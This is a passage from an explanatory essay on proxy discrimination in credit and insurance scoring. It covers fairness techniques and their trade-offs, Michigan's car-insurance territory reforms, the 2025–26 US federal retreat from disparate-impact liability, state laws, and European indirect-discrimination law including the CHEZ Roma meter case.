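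Even perfect records may not be enough if the groups live almost entirely apart. If nearly everyone in a postcode belongs to group A, the lender has no good way to estimate how often members of group B would default there. Lam gives the example of historically Black colleges, which very few white people attend, and recommends removing or replacing such values. The lender could also assume that the group effect is the same everywhere, but it could not check this assumption in the postcodes where it most needs it.

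Some insurers do have data on ethnicity. In the motor portfolio with five ethnic groups, Lindholm and colleagues measured how much of the variation in predicted claim rates came from differences between the groups' averages. The share was 8.9% when the model used ethnicity, 6.4% when it left ethnicity out, and 5.3% with the discrimination-free formula. Neutralising all the proxies at once therefore removed about a sixth of the 6.4%. Among drivers aged about 20, the share was around 30% with or without the formula.

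### When other variables absorb the signal

Dropping the district closes the gap completely only because the lender has no other inputs. Suppose the lender replaces the district with applicants' own income, using the low and high earners from the earlier test of approval rates, and that income makes no difference to default among people of the same group and district.

Income still predicts default after the lender removes the district, because low earners more often live in the low-income district and belong to group A. The new model gives low earners a score of 11.9% and high earners 5.8%. The gap between the groups is 3.5 points and the typical error is 3.1 points. Keeping the district and neutralising it would have produced a smaller gap and more accurate scores.

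Boonen, Fan and Quan's *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2026) found a similar effect with gender in data on 100,000 motor liability policies. The model predicted higher average costs for men when it included gender, but without it the model relied more on age and predicted higher average costs for women. A firm that drops a variable therefore needs to refit the model and test the result again.

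Dropping a variable makes more sense when the variable does little except reveal the protected attribute. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that a policyholder's native language may be such a variable in some countries. They contrast it with diabetes, which may be more common in some ethnic groups but also directly predicts health costs. Neutralising lets a health insurer keep using diabetes without using it to infer ethnicity.

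### Measuring the individual directly

A better replacement measures the cause of the loss. A lender can look at the money going in and out of an applicant's bank account, and a car insurer can record braking and speed. Lam treats cash-flow data as a measure of creditworthiness and zip code as a demographic variable that needs adjustment. The distinction is reasonable, but Lam assumes without testing that cash flow is not a proxy for race. Bank balances reflect income and wealth, which also differ between racial groups, so an auditor should test them like any other input.

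More accurate data can also widen the gap between groups. If the two-district lender could measure savings and every other cause of default, its average scores would match the groups' actual default rates of 13.1% and 5.8%. The gap would then grow from 4.4 points to 7.3. Members of group A with good savings would benefit, while those without savings would get worse scores than before.

A firm may also add individual data while still using location. According to The Markup's *Michigan's Fair and Reasonable Reforms Allowed Car Insurers to Charge More* (2024), Allstate's Drivewise programme tracks how customers drive and can raise the worst drivers' rates by at most 40%. In Michigan, moving from a mostly white area to a mostly Black one also raised Allstate's location adjustment by 40% on average.

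### Fairness constraints in training

A firm can also build a fairness target into the training of the model. The program then minimises:

prediction error + λ × unfairness

A larger λ produces a smaller gap but more error. The result also depends on how the firm defines "unfairness". Suppose the two-district lender wants to halve the gap between group averages to 2.2 points. Because the district is its only input, it has to cut the district's weight from 8 points to 4. This removes all of the proxy effect and a third of the other 6 points, and the typical error rises to 2.6 points.

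Another approach removes correlation with the attribute from the inputs before training. The analyst predicts each input from group membership and keeps only the part that group membership doesn't predict. For the two-district lender, this would make both groups' average scores 8.4%. But neighbours who differ only in group would get different scores. In the low-income district, members of group A would get 9.3% and members of group B 12.6%, although group A defaults more often there. The lender would also need to know each applicant's group to make the adjustment.

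Constraints on group outcomes can also rule out prices that contain no proxy discrimination. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses an invented insurer as an example, for which the protected attribute adds nothing to the prediction once the other inputs are known. The price based on those inputs still fails tests of equal outcomes, equal error rates and a strict form of calibration, because the inputs correlate with the attribute. Under a rule requiring equal outcomes, an insurer whose customers show this correlation could not use an input that a rival with different customers could use freely.

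### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is another model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity between groups. To find one, a lender trains many models with different inputs, settings or weights and measures the accuracy and adverse impact ratio of each. It rejects models that are much less accurate than the best one, then chooses the model with the highest ratio from the rest. With hundreds of overlapping inputs, models can be almost equally accurate overall and still rank individual applicants quite differently, so the lender often has several acceptable models to choose from.

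A model may look best out of hundreds partly by luck, so the lender should test it again on data not used in the search. A search based only on the adverse impact ratio may also pick a model with more proxies, as long as they happen to favour the disadvantaged group. Someone also has to decide how much accuracy to give up. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* treats the choice as easy when two algorithms produce the same result, but harder when their results are only comparable. It suggests that lawmakers could, over time, develop caps on variables' proxy power.

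Boonen and colleagues ran a related search using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates candidate models. They used it to combine one model designed for equal group averages with another designed to treat similar individuals alike. They then chose among the best combinations by giving accuracy a weight of 30% and three measures of fairness a combined 70%. The table compares the result with other models fitted to the same liability data using XGBoost.

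| Model | Prediction error | Equality of average premiums for women and men (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|
| Includes gender | 459.1 | 0.74 |
| Leaves out gender | 462.4 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination-free price | 461.3 | 0.88 |
| Removes correlation with gender from the inputs | 465.8 | 0.95 |
| Result of the search | 462.7 | 0.94 |

Compared with the model that leaves out gender, the search brought average premiums much closer together and raised the error by less than 0.1%. This is encouraging, but it concerns gender, not ethnicity or place. One of the two combined models also adjusts its inputs by gender, so it has the drawback described above.

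### How much accuracy is lost

All the errors in this table are within 1.5% of the smallest, but these small differences are a poor guide to how much information each model has lost. Most of the error comes from chance, because nobody can predict exactly which drivers will crash. In the two-district example, dropping the district raises the equivalent measure of error by only about 1%, even though the lender loses all its information about applicants. Neutralising the district raises the error by less than 0.1%.

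The discrimination-free price also has a slightly smaller error in the table than the model that leaves out gender. In theory it should be no more accurate, since the best prediction without gender uses everything the other inputs reveal about gender. The difference may be due to chance or to how XGBoost fits the data, so it is weak evidence that neutralising improves accuracy, but better evidence that neutralising need not reduce accuracy much.

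### How competitors and customers may respond

If only one firm changes its model, it may lose its safest customers. Suppose the two-district lender drops the district and charges everyone for an 8.4% risk of default. A rival that still uses the district can offer a much lower price to applicants in the high-income district, whose average risk is 4.4%. If they leave, the first lender keeps only borrowers who default at a rate of 12.4% and pay too little to cover it. It then has to raise its prices or stop lending. Insurers call this adverse selection. Neutralising the district gives these applicants less reason to leave, because it raises scores in the high-income district by only 1 point.

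Boonen and colleagues looked for signs of adverse selection by comparing the claims of customers whose prices would fall under a fairer model with those of customers whose prices would rise. With simpler regression models, the price cuts tended to go to lower-risk customers, which would help the insurer, but with XGBoost they tended to go to higher-risk customers. The researchers did not model competition, so it is unclear how many customers would switch insurers.

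A rule that applies to every firm prevents rivals from using the banned variable to undercut each other. But firms might still advertise less or close branches in areas where the rule makes prices too low to cover losses. They would also have a reason to invest in new data that can replace the banned variable.

### Michigan's limits on zip codes

In 2019 Michigan passed a law that banned car insurers, from July 2020, from setting prices by zip code, sex, marital status, home ownership, education, occupation or credit score. The law still allowed insurers to group risks "by territory", and they could draw the territories themselves.

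The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) examined the pricing documents of the state's seven largest car insurers. The reporters could match the territories of five of these insurers to census data.

| Insurer | Areas before the reform | Areas after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Allstate | Zip codes | 78,015 grid squares |
| State Farm | Zip codes | 176,688 grid squares |
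| Auto Club | Counties | Census tracts |
| Citizens | Census block groups | Census block groups |
| Liberty Mutual | Zip codes | 83 counties |

Michigan has nearly a thousand zip codes, so the grids could follow racial boundaries much more closely. But Allstate's grid changed little, because the company calculated the new rates from its old zip code rates. Of the squares where the rate jumped by at least 10% from a neighbouring square, 84% lay along a zip code boundary.

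The reporters ranked each insurer's territories by how much they added to a customer's price. On average, 64% of Black residents lived in the most expensive fifth. For Allstate and Liberty Mutual, the documents also allowed a comparison with the period before the reform.

| Share living in the most expensive fifth of territories | Black residents, before | Black residents, after | White residents, before | White residents, after |
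|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate | 67% | 69% | 19% | 28% |
| Liberty Mutual | 74% | 76% | 26% | 41% |

The racial gap narrowed, but only because more white residents lived in expensive territories. Part of this change may come from the new maps, since a fifth of the territories can contain a different share of the population once the boundaries move. After Liberty Mutual switched to larger areas, Detroit residents had the same location rate as everyone else in Wayne County, but that rate was still 50% above the company's state median.

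The insurers objected that The Markup had ignored the cost of claims in each area. This is a fair objection to concluding that Black drivers paid too much for their risk, but the reporters did not test whether they did. Insurers also pointed to heavy traffic in densely populated areas, but that explanation seems incomplete. Even within Auto Club's densest areas, over 70% of Black residents lived in the most expensive parts, compared with about 25% of white residents.

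Premiums fell by an average of 18.8%, or $357, in the five years after the reform, according to a study commissioned by the legislature and reported by Araullo in *Michigan auto insurance premiums down 18.8% five years after no-fault reform*. The study attributed the drop to drivers choosing limited medical cover or none, which the same reform had made possible. Nearly 30% of drivers had chosen a lower limit by 2024, as Bridge Michigan reports in *Did auto insurance overhaul help Michigan motorists?* Drivers in Wayne County saved the most, $539 a year, according to WRIF's *Wayne County Drivers Save $539 Per Year Following Michigan Insurance Reform* (2025), but they had paid some of the highest premiums before the reform.

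Early figures from University of Michigan researchers suggest that the limits on zip codes did little to bring Detroit's prices closer to the state average. The researchers estimate that average premiums fell from $3,106 to $2,535 across the state and from $6,314 to $5,146 in Detroit, according to Insurance Business's *Report finds Michigan auto insurance rates remain high despite reform law*. Both fell by about 18%, so Detroit drivers still paid about twice the state average.

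## United States law on proxies and unequal effects

Michigan's law lists variables that car insurers may not use, whereas federal discrimination law lists protected attributes, such as race. Under federal law, a firm may use almost any other fact about a person, including her zip code, unless it intends to discriminate or, under some statutes, the use has an unjustified unequal effect. A variable can therefore be lawful in a credit card model and unlawful in a mortgage model.

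### What federal law protects

No general federal statute bars firms from scoring people by their income or address. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects one source of income, public assistance. A lender may not treat an applicant worse because her income comes from public assistance, but it may refuse her if the income is too small. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists all the attributes the Act protects, which include having exercised rights under federal consumer credit law, for instance by disputing an error in a credit report.

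The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) explains that the Fair Housing Act protects familial status, which mainly means having children under 18 at home. The Act covers sales, rentals, loans for buying or improving a home, and loans secured on one. A mortgage lender that marks down large households may therefore face a claim from families with children, but a credit card company might not, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects marital status but not familial status.

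Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets lenders ask how many dependants an applicant has, how old they are and what they cost, as long as they ask without regard to sex, race or any other protected attribute. Lenders may not ask whether an applicant plans to have children, or use statistics on how likely a group is to have children and lose income as a result. The CFPB did not change the rules on what lenders may ask in 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

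The states regulate most insurance. Their laws typically ban "unfairly discriminatory" rates, which traditionally means price differences that expected costs do not support. An insurer can usually defend pricing by location under such a law by showing that claims cost more in the areas where it charges more, whatever the effect on ethnic groups. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also applies the Fair Housing Act to home insurance, over insurers' objections. For car insurance and shop prices, the main federal protection is a Reconstruction-era civil rights statute that bans only intentional racial discrimination in contracts.

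| Product | Main federal statute | Is an unjustified unequal effect enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or home-improvement loan | Fair Housing Act | Yes |
| Credit card, car loan or personal loan | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed |
| Home insurance | Fair Housing Act | Yes, under HUD's existing rules |
| Car insurance, shop prices | Civil rights statute on contracts | No |

### Income as a protected ground in broadband

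Federal law on broadband access is unusual because it explicitly covers discrimination based on income. The infrastructure law of 2021 told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to prevent "digital discrimination" in access to broadband based on income level, race, ethnicity, colour, religion or national origin. In 2023 the FCC adopted a rule against both intentional discrimination and unjustified unequal effects. Providers could defend a difference in service by showing that eliminating it was not technically or economically feasible.

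Industry groups challenged the rule in the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, arguing that Congress had banned only intentional discrimination. Limiting the ban in this way would matter less for income than for race. A provider that upgrades richer streets first because richer households buy more is choosing by income, and may be doing so deliberately. If it does not intend to exclude an ethnic group, a ban on intentional racial discrimination would not cover its choice. The statute itself lists income, so striking down the FCC's rule would not remove income from the list.

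### Deliberate use of a proxy

Deliberately using a proxy is disparate treatment. A lender serving two districts that scores applicants by district to get fewer customers from group A is therefore in the same legal position as one that scores them by group, even if district is an accurate predictor.

Firms rarely record such a motive, so courts infer it. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court listed kinds of evidence that can help show intent, including the history of a decision, departures from the usual procedure and the size of the unequal effect. An auditor's findings can therefore still help a claimant who has to prove intent. A lender would struggle to explain why it kept a variable that sharply lowered one group's approval rate but barely improved the model's predictions.

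Knowing that a policy will disadvantage a group does not by itself make the policy intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for public jobs, although almost all veterans were men. The question was whether the state had chosen the policy because of its effect on women or merely in spite of it. By the same reasoning, a lender that learns from an audit that district partly stands in for ethnic group, but keeps using district because it makes the model more accurate, has probably not committed disparate treatment.

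This leaves a large gap for machine learning. A program that gives weight to zip codes because they reduce its errors has no motive, and its developers may not know why the zip codes help. Hellman's "Unintentional Redlining" is such a case. Disparate-impact law is the main way to challenge such a program.

### Disparate impact in three steps

A disparate-impact claim normally proceeds in three steps, and the burden of proof moves between the two sides.

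1. The claimant identifies a policy and shows that it has an unequal effect on a protected group.
2. The firm shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that another policy would meet the need with a smaller unequal effect.

Suppose an applicant from group A challenges the two-district lender over a mortgage. She can show that the lender approves 54% of group A and 71% of group B, and that its use of the district causes the difference. The lender can answer that default is almost three times as common in the low-income district. She might then propose the neutralised score, which cuts the gap in average scores from 4.4 points to 3.3 but is slightly less accurate.

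The case could depend on how much accuracy a lender must give up. Under the old wording of Regulation B, a practice was lawful if less unequal means could not reasonably achieve the business need "as well". The lender would argue that a less accurate score does not meet the need as well, and the applicant would reply that the loss of accuracy is too small to matter. Neither has to settle whether the district is a proxy, because the legal test concerns effects and alternatives. Even a variable with a wholly legitimate link to default can fail at the third step. Evidence of a proxy effect would still help the applicant, because a lender can hardly claim a business need to infer people's ethnicity.

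The leading case is *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Texas charity complained that the state had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mainly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it limited them. A claimant must point to a policy that causes the statistical gap, and a court must give the defendant room to explain the interest the policy serves.

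### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review the rules behind them. The order describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. This overstates the law, given the limits in *Inclusive Communities*. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues more carefully that the business-need defence often gives little protection in practice, so cautious firms try to equalise outcomes anyway. It supports this mainly with dissenting opinions and the work of legal critics, not with evidence of how often firms do it.

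The change that affects scoring models most directly is the CFPB rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Regulation B had included an "effects test" since 1977. The CFPB deleted it and added that the Act does not provide for one. Under the new official commentary, a lender is liable for a neutral criterion only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected attribute. Because this wording includes "advantaging", a lender that picks a variable to help a minority group could be as liable as one that picks it to exclude them.

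The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most from opponents. Many argued that intent is especially hard to prove when software sets the weights. The CFPB replied that disparate-impact liability could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit, and that in any case the agency could not override Congress's choice. Some lenders who supported the change asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own models, partly because state laws may require such checks. The CFPB declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

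The same rule weakens protection against redlining. Regulation B used to forbid "acts or practices" that would discourage people from applying because of a protected attribute. Regulators could use this against a lender that put no branches or advertising in Black neighbourhoods. The new version covers only statements and images, and encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging others. NCLC expects more lenders to leave out whole neighbourhoods as a result, though claimants can still challenge this under the Fair Housing Act for housing loans.

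In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel agreed with the CFPB that the credit act covers only intentional discrimination. In August the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims of any kind and agreed to ease some obligations it had imposed in three earlier cases involving car dealers, according to its announcement. It will still bring cases of intentional discrimination under the credit act.

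The FTC also gave up a theory that it could in principle have used against a retailer whose location-based prices fell more heavily on one ethnic group. Between 2022 and 2024, it treated unequal average prices for different racial groups as an "unfair" practice under its general consumer protection statute, which covers almost the whole economy. But it used the theory only in settlements and in complaints that no court had ruled on. The theory was always legally fragile because the statute lists no protected groups and has no third step about alternatives.

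The FTC also objects to BISG, the method of estimating race from names and addresses, because of its high error rates for minorities. These errors do not consistently exaggerate discrimination. McCartan and colleagues found that, among voters, the standard estimates can understate a racial gap by more than half.

HUD has gone less far. In January 2026 it proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leave the matter to the courts. It had not finalized the proposal by August, when it reopened the comment period and proposed to remove similar provisions from its rules for recipients of federal funds. Removing the regulations would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, and HUD says its proposal would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. But claimants would lose a federal regulation that sets out who must prove what, and probably an agency willing to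 bring their cases.

### Whether the credit act covers unequal effects

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers unequal effects. The CFPB bases its answer on the Act's wording, which forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a listed attribute. It reads these words as concerning the lender's reasons. It contrasts them with the Fair Housing Act, which also forbids a seller or landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and with employment law, which forbids acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. The Supreme Court gave weight to such phrases when it held that those statutes cover unequal effects.

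The Age Discrimination in Employment Act supports the CFPB's approach. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a plurality of the Supreme Court read the paragraph of the Act that contains the phrase about adverse effects as covering disparate impact. The justices agreed that the preceding paragraph, which lacks the phrase, does not cover it.

The old effects test rested on a statement in a 1976 Senate report that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB argues that a committee report cannot supply what the statute lacks. Some of its supporters add that the report came two years after Congress first wrote the key words, but this second argument is weak because Congress had the report when it re-enacted the whole Act in 1976.

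Opponents also make arguments from the text:

- The Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case that established disparate impact in employment law, three years before Congress used it in the credit act. The CFPB answers that the Court used "because of" in the same case without any apparent difference in meaning.
- Punitive damages under the Act depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB answers that there are degrees of intent, and counts reckless disregard of the law as one of them.
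- Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination, and passed neither. The CFPB gives little weight to what later Congresses failed to do.

The CFPB has more difficulty with section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. That section forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race and the other listed attributes, with no phrase about effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB distinguishes it by pointing to an exemption in the same section for property appraisers, who may consider anything except the protected attributes. An appraiser who considers the quality of local schools is not acting because of race, so he would not need the exemption if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The credit act's exemptions, by contrast, let lenders ask about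 or use the protected attributes themselves, such as age in a statistically sound scoring system.

The statutes do differ in this way, but the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraiser exemption well after it first passed section 805. A court that agrees with the CFPB would have to interpret two similarly worded bans on lending discrimination differently, partly because of a later exemption for another profession.

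Lower courts have mostly favoured the opponents, without examining the text closely. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit act, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed, without deciding, that such claims are possible. The CFPB is right that these decisions contain little analysis, so they may carry little weight with a court that considers the question afresh.

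Such a court would not have to defer to the CFPB either. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* makes the related point that neither an agency nor the president can repeal a law that Congress has passed. A rejected borrower can therefore still sue and argue that the CFPB is wrong. But the credit act protects lenders who follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. That defence may make it hard to recover damages for what lenders do while the rule is in force.

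Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, in May 2026. It argues that the rule contradicts the Act, that the CFPB did not properly weigh costs and benefits or answer comments, and that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue it. According to NCLC, the Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect while the case was pending.

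The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the other suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The plaintiffs challenge the deletion of the effects test, the narrower rule on discouragement and new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC is one of the organisations representing them, so its account of the rule comes from an opponent in court. Because the cases are in two federal circuits, the appeals courts could eventually disagree, which would make a Supreme Court decision more likely.

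### State law

The federal changes do not bind states when they apply their own laws. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has some statute on credit discrimination, and those of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are especially strong. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. In September, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states stated in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that their civil rights laws still cover unjustified unequal effects and that federal agencies cannot change this by memorandum. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it warns lenders that states may bring cases that federal agencies no longer will.

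In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, without admitting wrongdoing. One claim concerned its model's use of the "cohort default rate", the share of former students of an applicant's college who default on their loans. According to the attorney general, using this rate led to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects.

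Like neighbourhood income, the cohort default rate is a group figure that the lender assigns to every member, including those who are much better risks than the average. The settlement suggests that a state could challenge a zip code variable on the same grounds, but it is not a precedent because no court ruled on whether using the cohort default rate was unlawful.

A 2021 Colorado law regulates insurers' data more directly. It forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability and several other attributes. Discrimination is unfair under the law if the data correlate with a protected attribute, their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group, and that outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" with the underlying insurance practice, including losses. An insurer can therefore defend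 a location variable that predicts claims, but perhaps not the part of the variable's weight that comes from its correlation with race.

Colorado's regulator has put this into effect in stages, first requiring life insurers to set up systems for overseeing their data and models, then extending these requirements to car and health insurers in October 2025. In 2023 it also drafted numerical tests for life insurers, which would go further than these requirements.

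New York's insurance regulator issued a circular in July 2024 on AI and outside consumer data. It expects an insurer to show that such data do not act as a proxy for a protected attribute in a way that leads to unfair discrimination. The insurer must look for disproportionate effects, then for a legitimate explanation, and then for a less discriminatory alternative. These are essentially the three steps of a disparate-impact case, but the insurer must take them before anyone complains.

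Laws on personalised prices instead regulate the use of personal data, whatever its effect on protected groups. A New York State law that took effect in November 2025 requires many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data. A federal judge had dismissed a challenge by retailers, who argued that the notice requirement violated their freedom of speech. The law exempts taxi and ride-hailing companies that use location only to calculate a fare from the distance and length of a trip. It therefore treats using location to measure the cost of a trip differently from using it to infer something about the customer. A seller that gives the notice may still charge more in one neighbourhood than another, but New York City's council approved a ban in November 2026 that would prohibit this.

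### Whether reducing an unequal effect is itself discrimination

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not consider applicants' race in admissions. The case did not concern credit or disparate impact, but federal agencies cite it to argue that disparate-impact law is constitutionally suspect. They say that to avoid liability, a lender must examine its results by race and change its model in response, and that this is a decision based on race. The CFPB and the FTC quote Justice Scalia's earlier remark that disparate-impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales".

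Opponents reply that the universities gave individual applicants an advantage because of their race, whereas a lender that changes its model still applies the same formula to everyone. Some also told the CFPB that credit is not a zero-sum competition like college admissions, which is only partly true. When the two-district lender neutralises the district, scores improve by 1 point in one district and worsen by 1 point in the other, so some applicants lose. But they lose because of where they live, and members of both groups live in each district.

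The constitutional argument also applies to lenders only indirectly, because the Equal Protection Clause restricts governments, not private companies. The agencies are concerned that the government forces companies to consider race. If a lender changes its model voluntarily, the issue is instead whether the change counts as disparate treatment under the credit act or another statute, which probably depends on how the lender makes the change.

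| Change to the model | How the lender uses race data | Does an applicant's own race affect the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a less discriminatory model | To compare finished models | No |
| Neutralise the proxy | To fit the model | No |
| Remove each input's correlation with race | To adjust every applicant's data | Yes |
| Set separate approval thresholds by race | To decide each application | Yes |

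Separate thresholds for each race are the clearest case of disparate treatment, since two applicants with identical finances can get different decisions because of their race. Removing each input's correlation with race has the same problem.

Choosing a less discriminatory model is more contested. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the closest precedent. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A lender that compares models before using any of them seems closer to an employer designing a test than to New Haven,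 which took away results that particular people had already earned.

A later case concerned Boston's use of zip codes in admissions to its selective public schools. For the 2021–22 school year, the city filled 80% of places by ranking pupils within each zip code, and the share of places going to white and Asian pupils fell from about 61% to 49%. A federal appeals court upheld the plan in December 2023, after the Harvard decision, partly because these pupils still won more places than their share of the city's school-age population. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later, over the dissent of two justices. The outcome suggests that a neutral rule can survive a legal challenge even if its authors hoped to change the racial balance. However, the Court had warned in the Harvard decision that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", and its refusal to hear the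 Boston case sets no precedent.

Neutralising a proxy is probably easier to defend than searching for a model with a smaller gap between groups. Neutralising can even widen that gap, which makes it harder to describe as racial balancing. But courts have not settled whether using race data to fit the model is itself disparate treatment.

The CFPB's reference to "advantaging" means that a lender's reasons for changing its model matter. Suppose a lender tests its model to satisfy a state regulator, finds a gap between Black and white applicants, and reduces the weight on neighbourhood income. If its records show that it wanted to approve more Black applicants, a rejected white applicant could cite those records as evidence of intent. The lender can say it made the change to stop race from affecting the score if the records show that part of the weight came from a correlation with race and did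 not reflect income or ability to repay.

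## Indirect discrimination and protected place of residence in other countries

The US federal government has retreated from disparate impact, but Europe has done nothing closely comparable. A European lender that gives people lower scores for living in a poor neighbourhood may have to justify the effect on an ethnic minority, whatever the lender's motive. France and Quebec go further by directly prohibiting discrimination based on place of residence or poverty, so a claimant need not show that either is a proxy for race.

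### The European and British test

The European Union's racial equality directive of 2000 covers goods and services available to the public. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, and a firm can almost never justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of some ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Langenbucher (2022) notes in *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* that few loans fall under the separate directive on sex discrimination, because it applies only to services offered regardless of who the customer is.

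Britain's Equality Act 2010 applies much the same test to race, sex, age, disability, religion and several other attributes. The firm must show that its rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

| Issue | American fair housing law | EU and British law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must show the unequal effect? | Claimant | Claimant |
| Who must show a good reason for the rule? | Firm | Firm |
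| Who must deal with less unequal alternatives? | Claimant | Firm |
| Can a rule fail if there is no alternative? | Usually not | Yes, if the harm outweighs the aim |

The main difference is that an American applicant in the two-district example has to propose the neutralised score as an alternative, whereas in Europe the lender has to explain why it could not use such a score. The European rule is a considerable advantage for the applicant, who cannot see the lender's data or test other models.

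A claimant also does not have to explain why the rule harms her group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil service promotion test that older and ethnic minority candidates failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify. The court held that the claimants had to show that the test caused the disadvantage, but not why it did. This should help people who challenge a model with hundreds of inputs. A comparison of postcodes like the one Citizens Advice made for British car insurance could help a driver show a disadvantage, though the insurer could then answer with its claims records.

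Remedies differ less between countries than burdens of proof do. EU law requires sanctions to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but leaves the details to each member state. In Britain, if a firm did not intend to discriminate indirectly, the court must consider other remedies before it awards damages. The US Supreme Court has similarly said that remedies for disparate impact in housing should focus on ending the offending practice.

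### Electricity meters in a Roma district

The leading European case on area-level rules is *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2015. In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ moved the meters in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, to a height of six to seven metres on pylons. In other districts it put meters at 1.7 metres. The company said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections.

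Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, suspected that CHEZ was overcharging her but could not read her meter. She complained to Bulgaria's anti-discrimination commission in 2008, although she was not Roma herself. The commission first found indirect discrimination, and later direct discrimination. CHEZ appealed, and a court in Sofia asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the directive.

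The Court of Justice held that Nikolova could rely on the directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It also held that the practice was direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. The fact that other people lived there too did not rule this out. The Sofia court could consider several pieces of evidence:

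- CHEZ had put meters out of reach only in districts known to be mainly Roma.
- It had said in other cases that Roma people were responsible for most of the tampering.
- It offered no proof of the tampering, which it called common knowledge.
- It treated every resident as a potential offender, whether or not anyone had touched their meter.

If this evidence raised a presumption of discrimination, CHEZ would have to prove that ethnicity had played no part.

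Even if CHEZ succeeded, the practice could be indirect discrimination. A rule that singles out districts with many cases of tampering appears neutral, but this one affected a much larger proportion of Roma people than of others. The Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud and accidents was a legitimate aim, and that placing meters high up probably helped. But CHEZ would have to prove how much tampering had occurred and why a major risk remained. The Sofia court would also have to consider whether less restrictive measures would work, since other companies had reportedly returned their meters to a normal height. If no other measure would work, the court would still have to weigh the aim against the harm to residents, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

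The Court of Justice said CHEZ did not seem able to justify the practice, but left the final decision to the Sofia court, which never gave one. According to *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*, by the Justice Initiative, which represented Nikolova, the company agreed to change the meters before judgment. In February 2016 it began installing accessible smart meters for more than 900 households.

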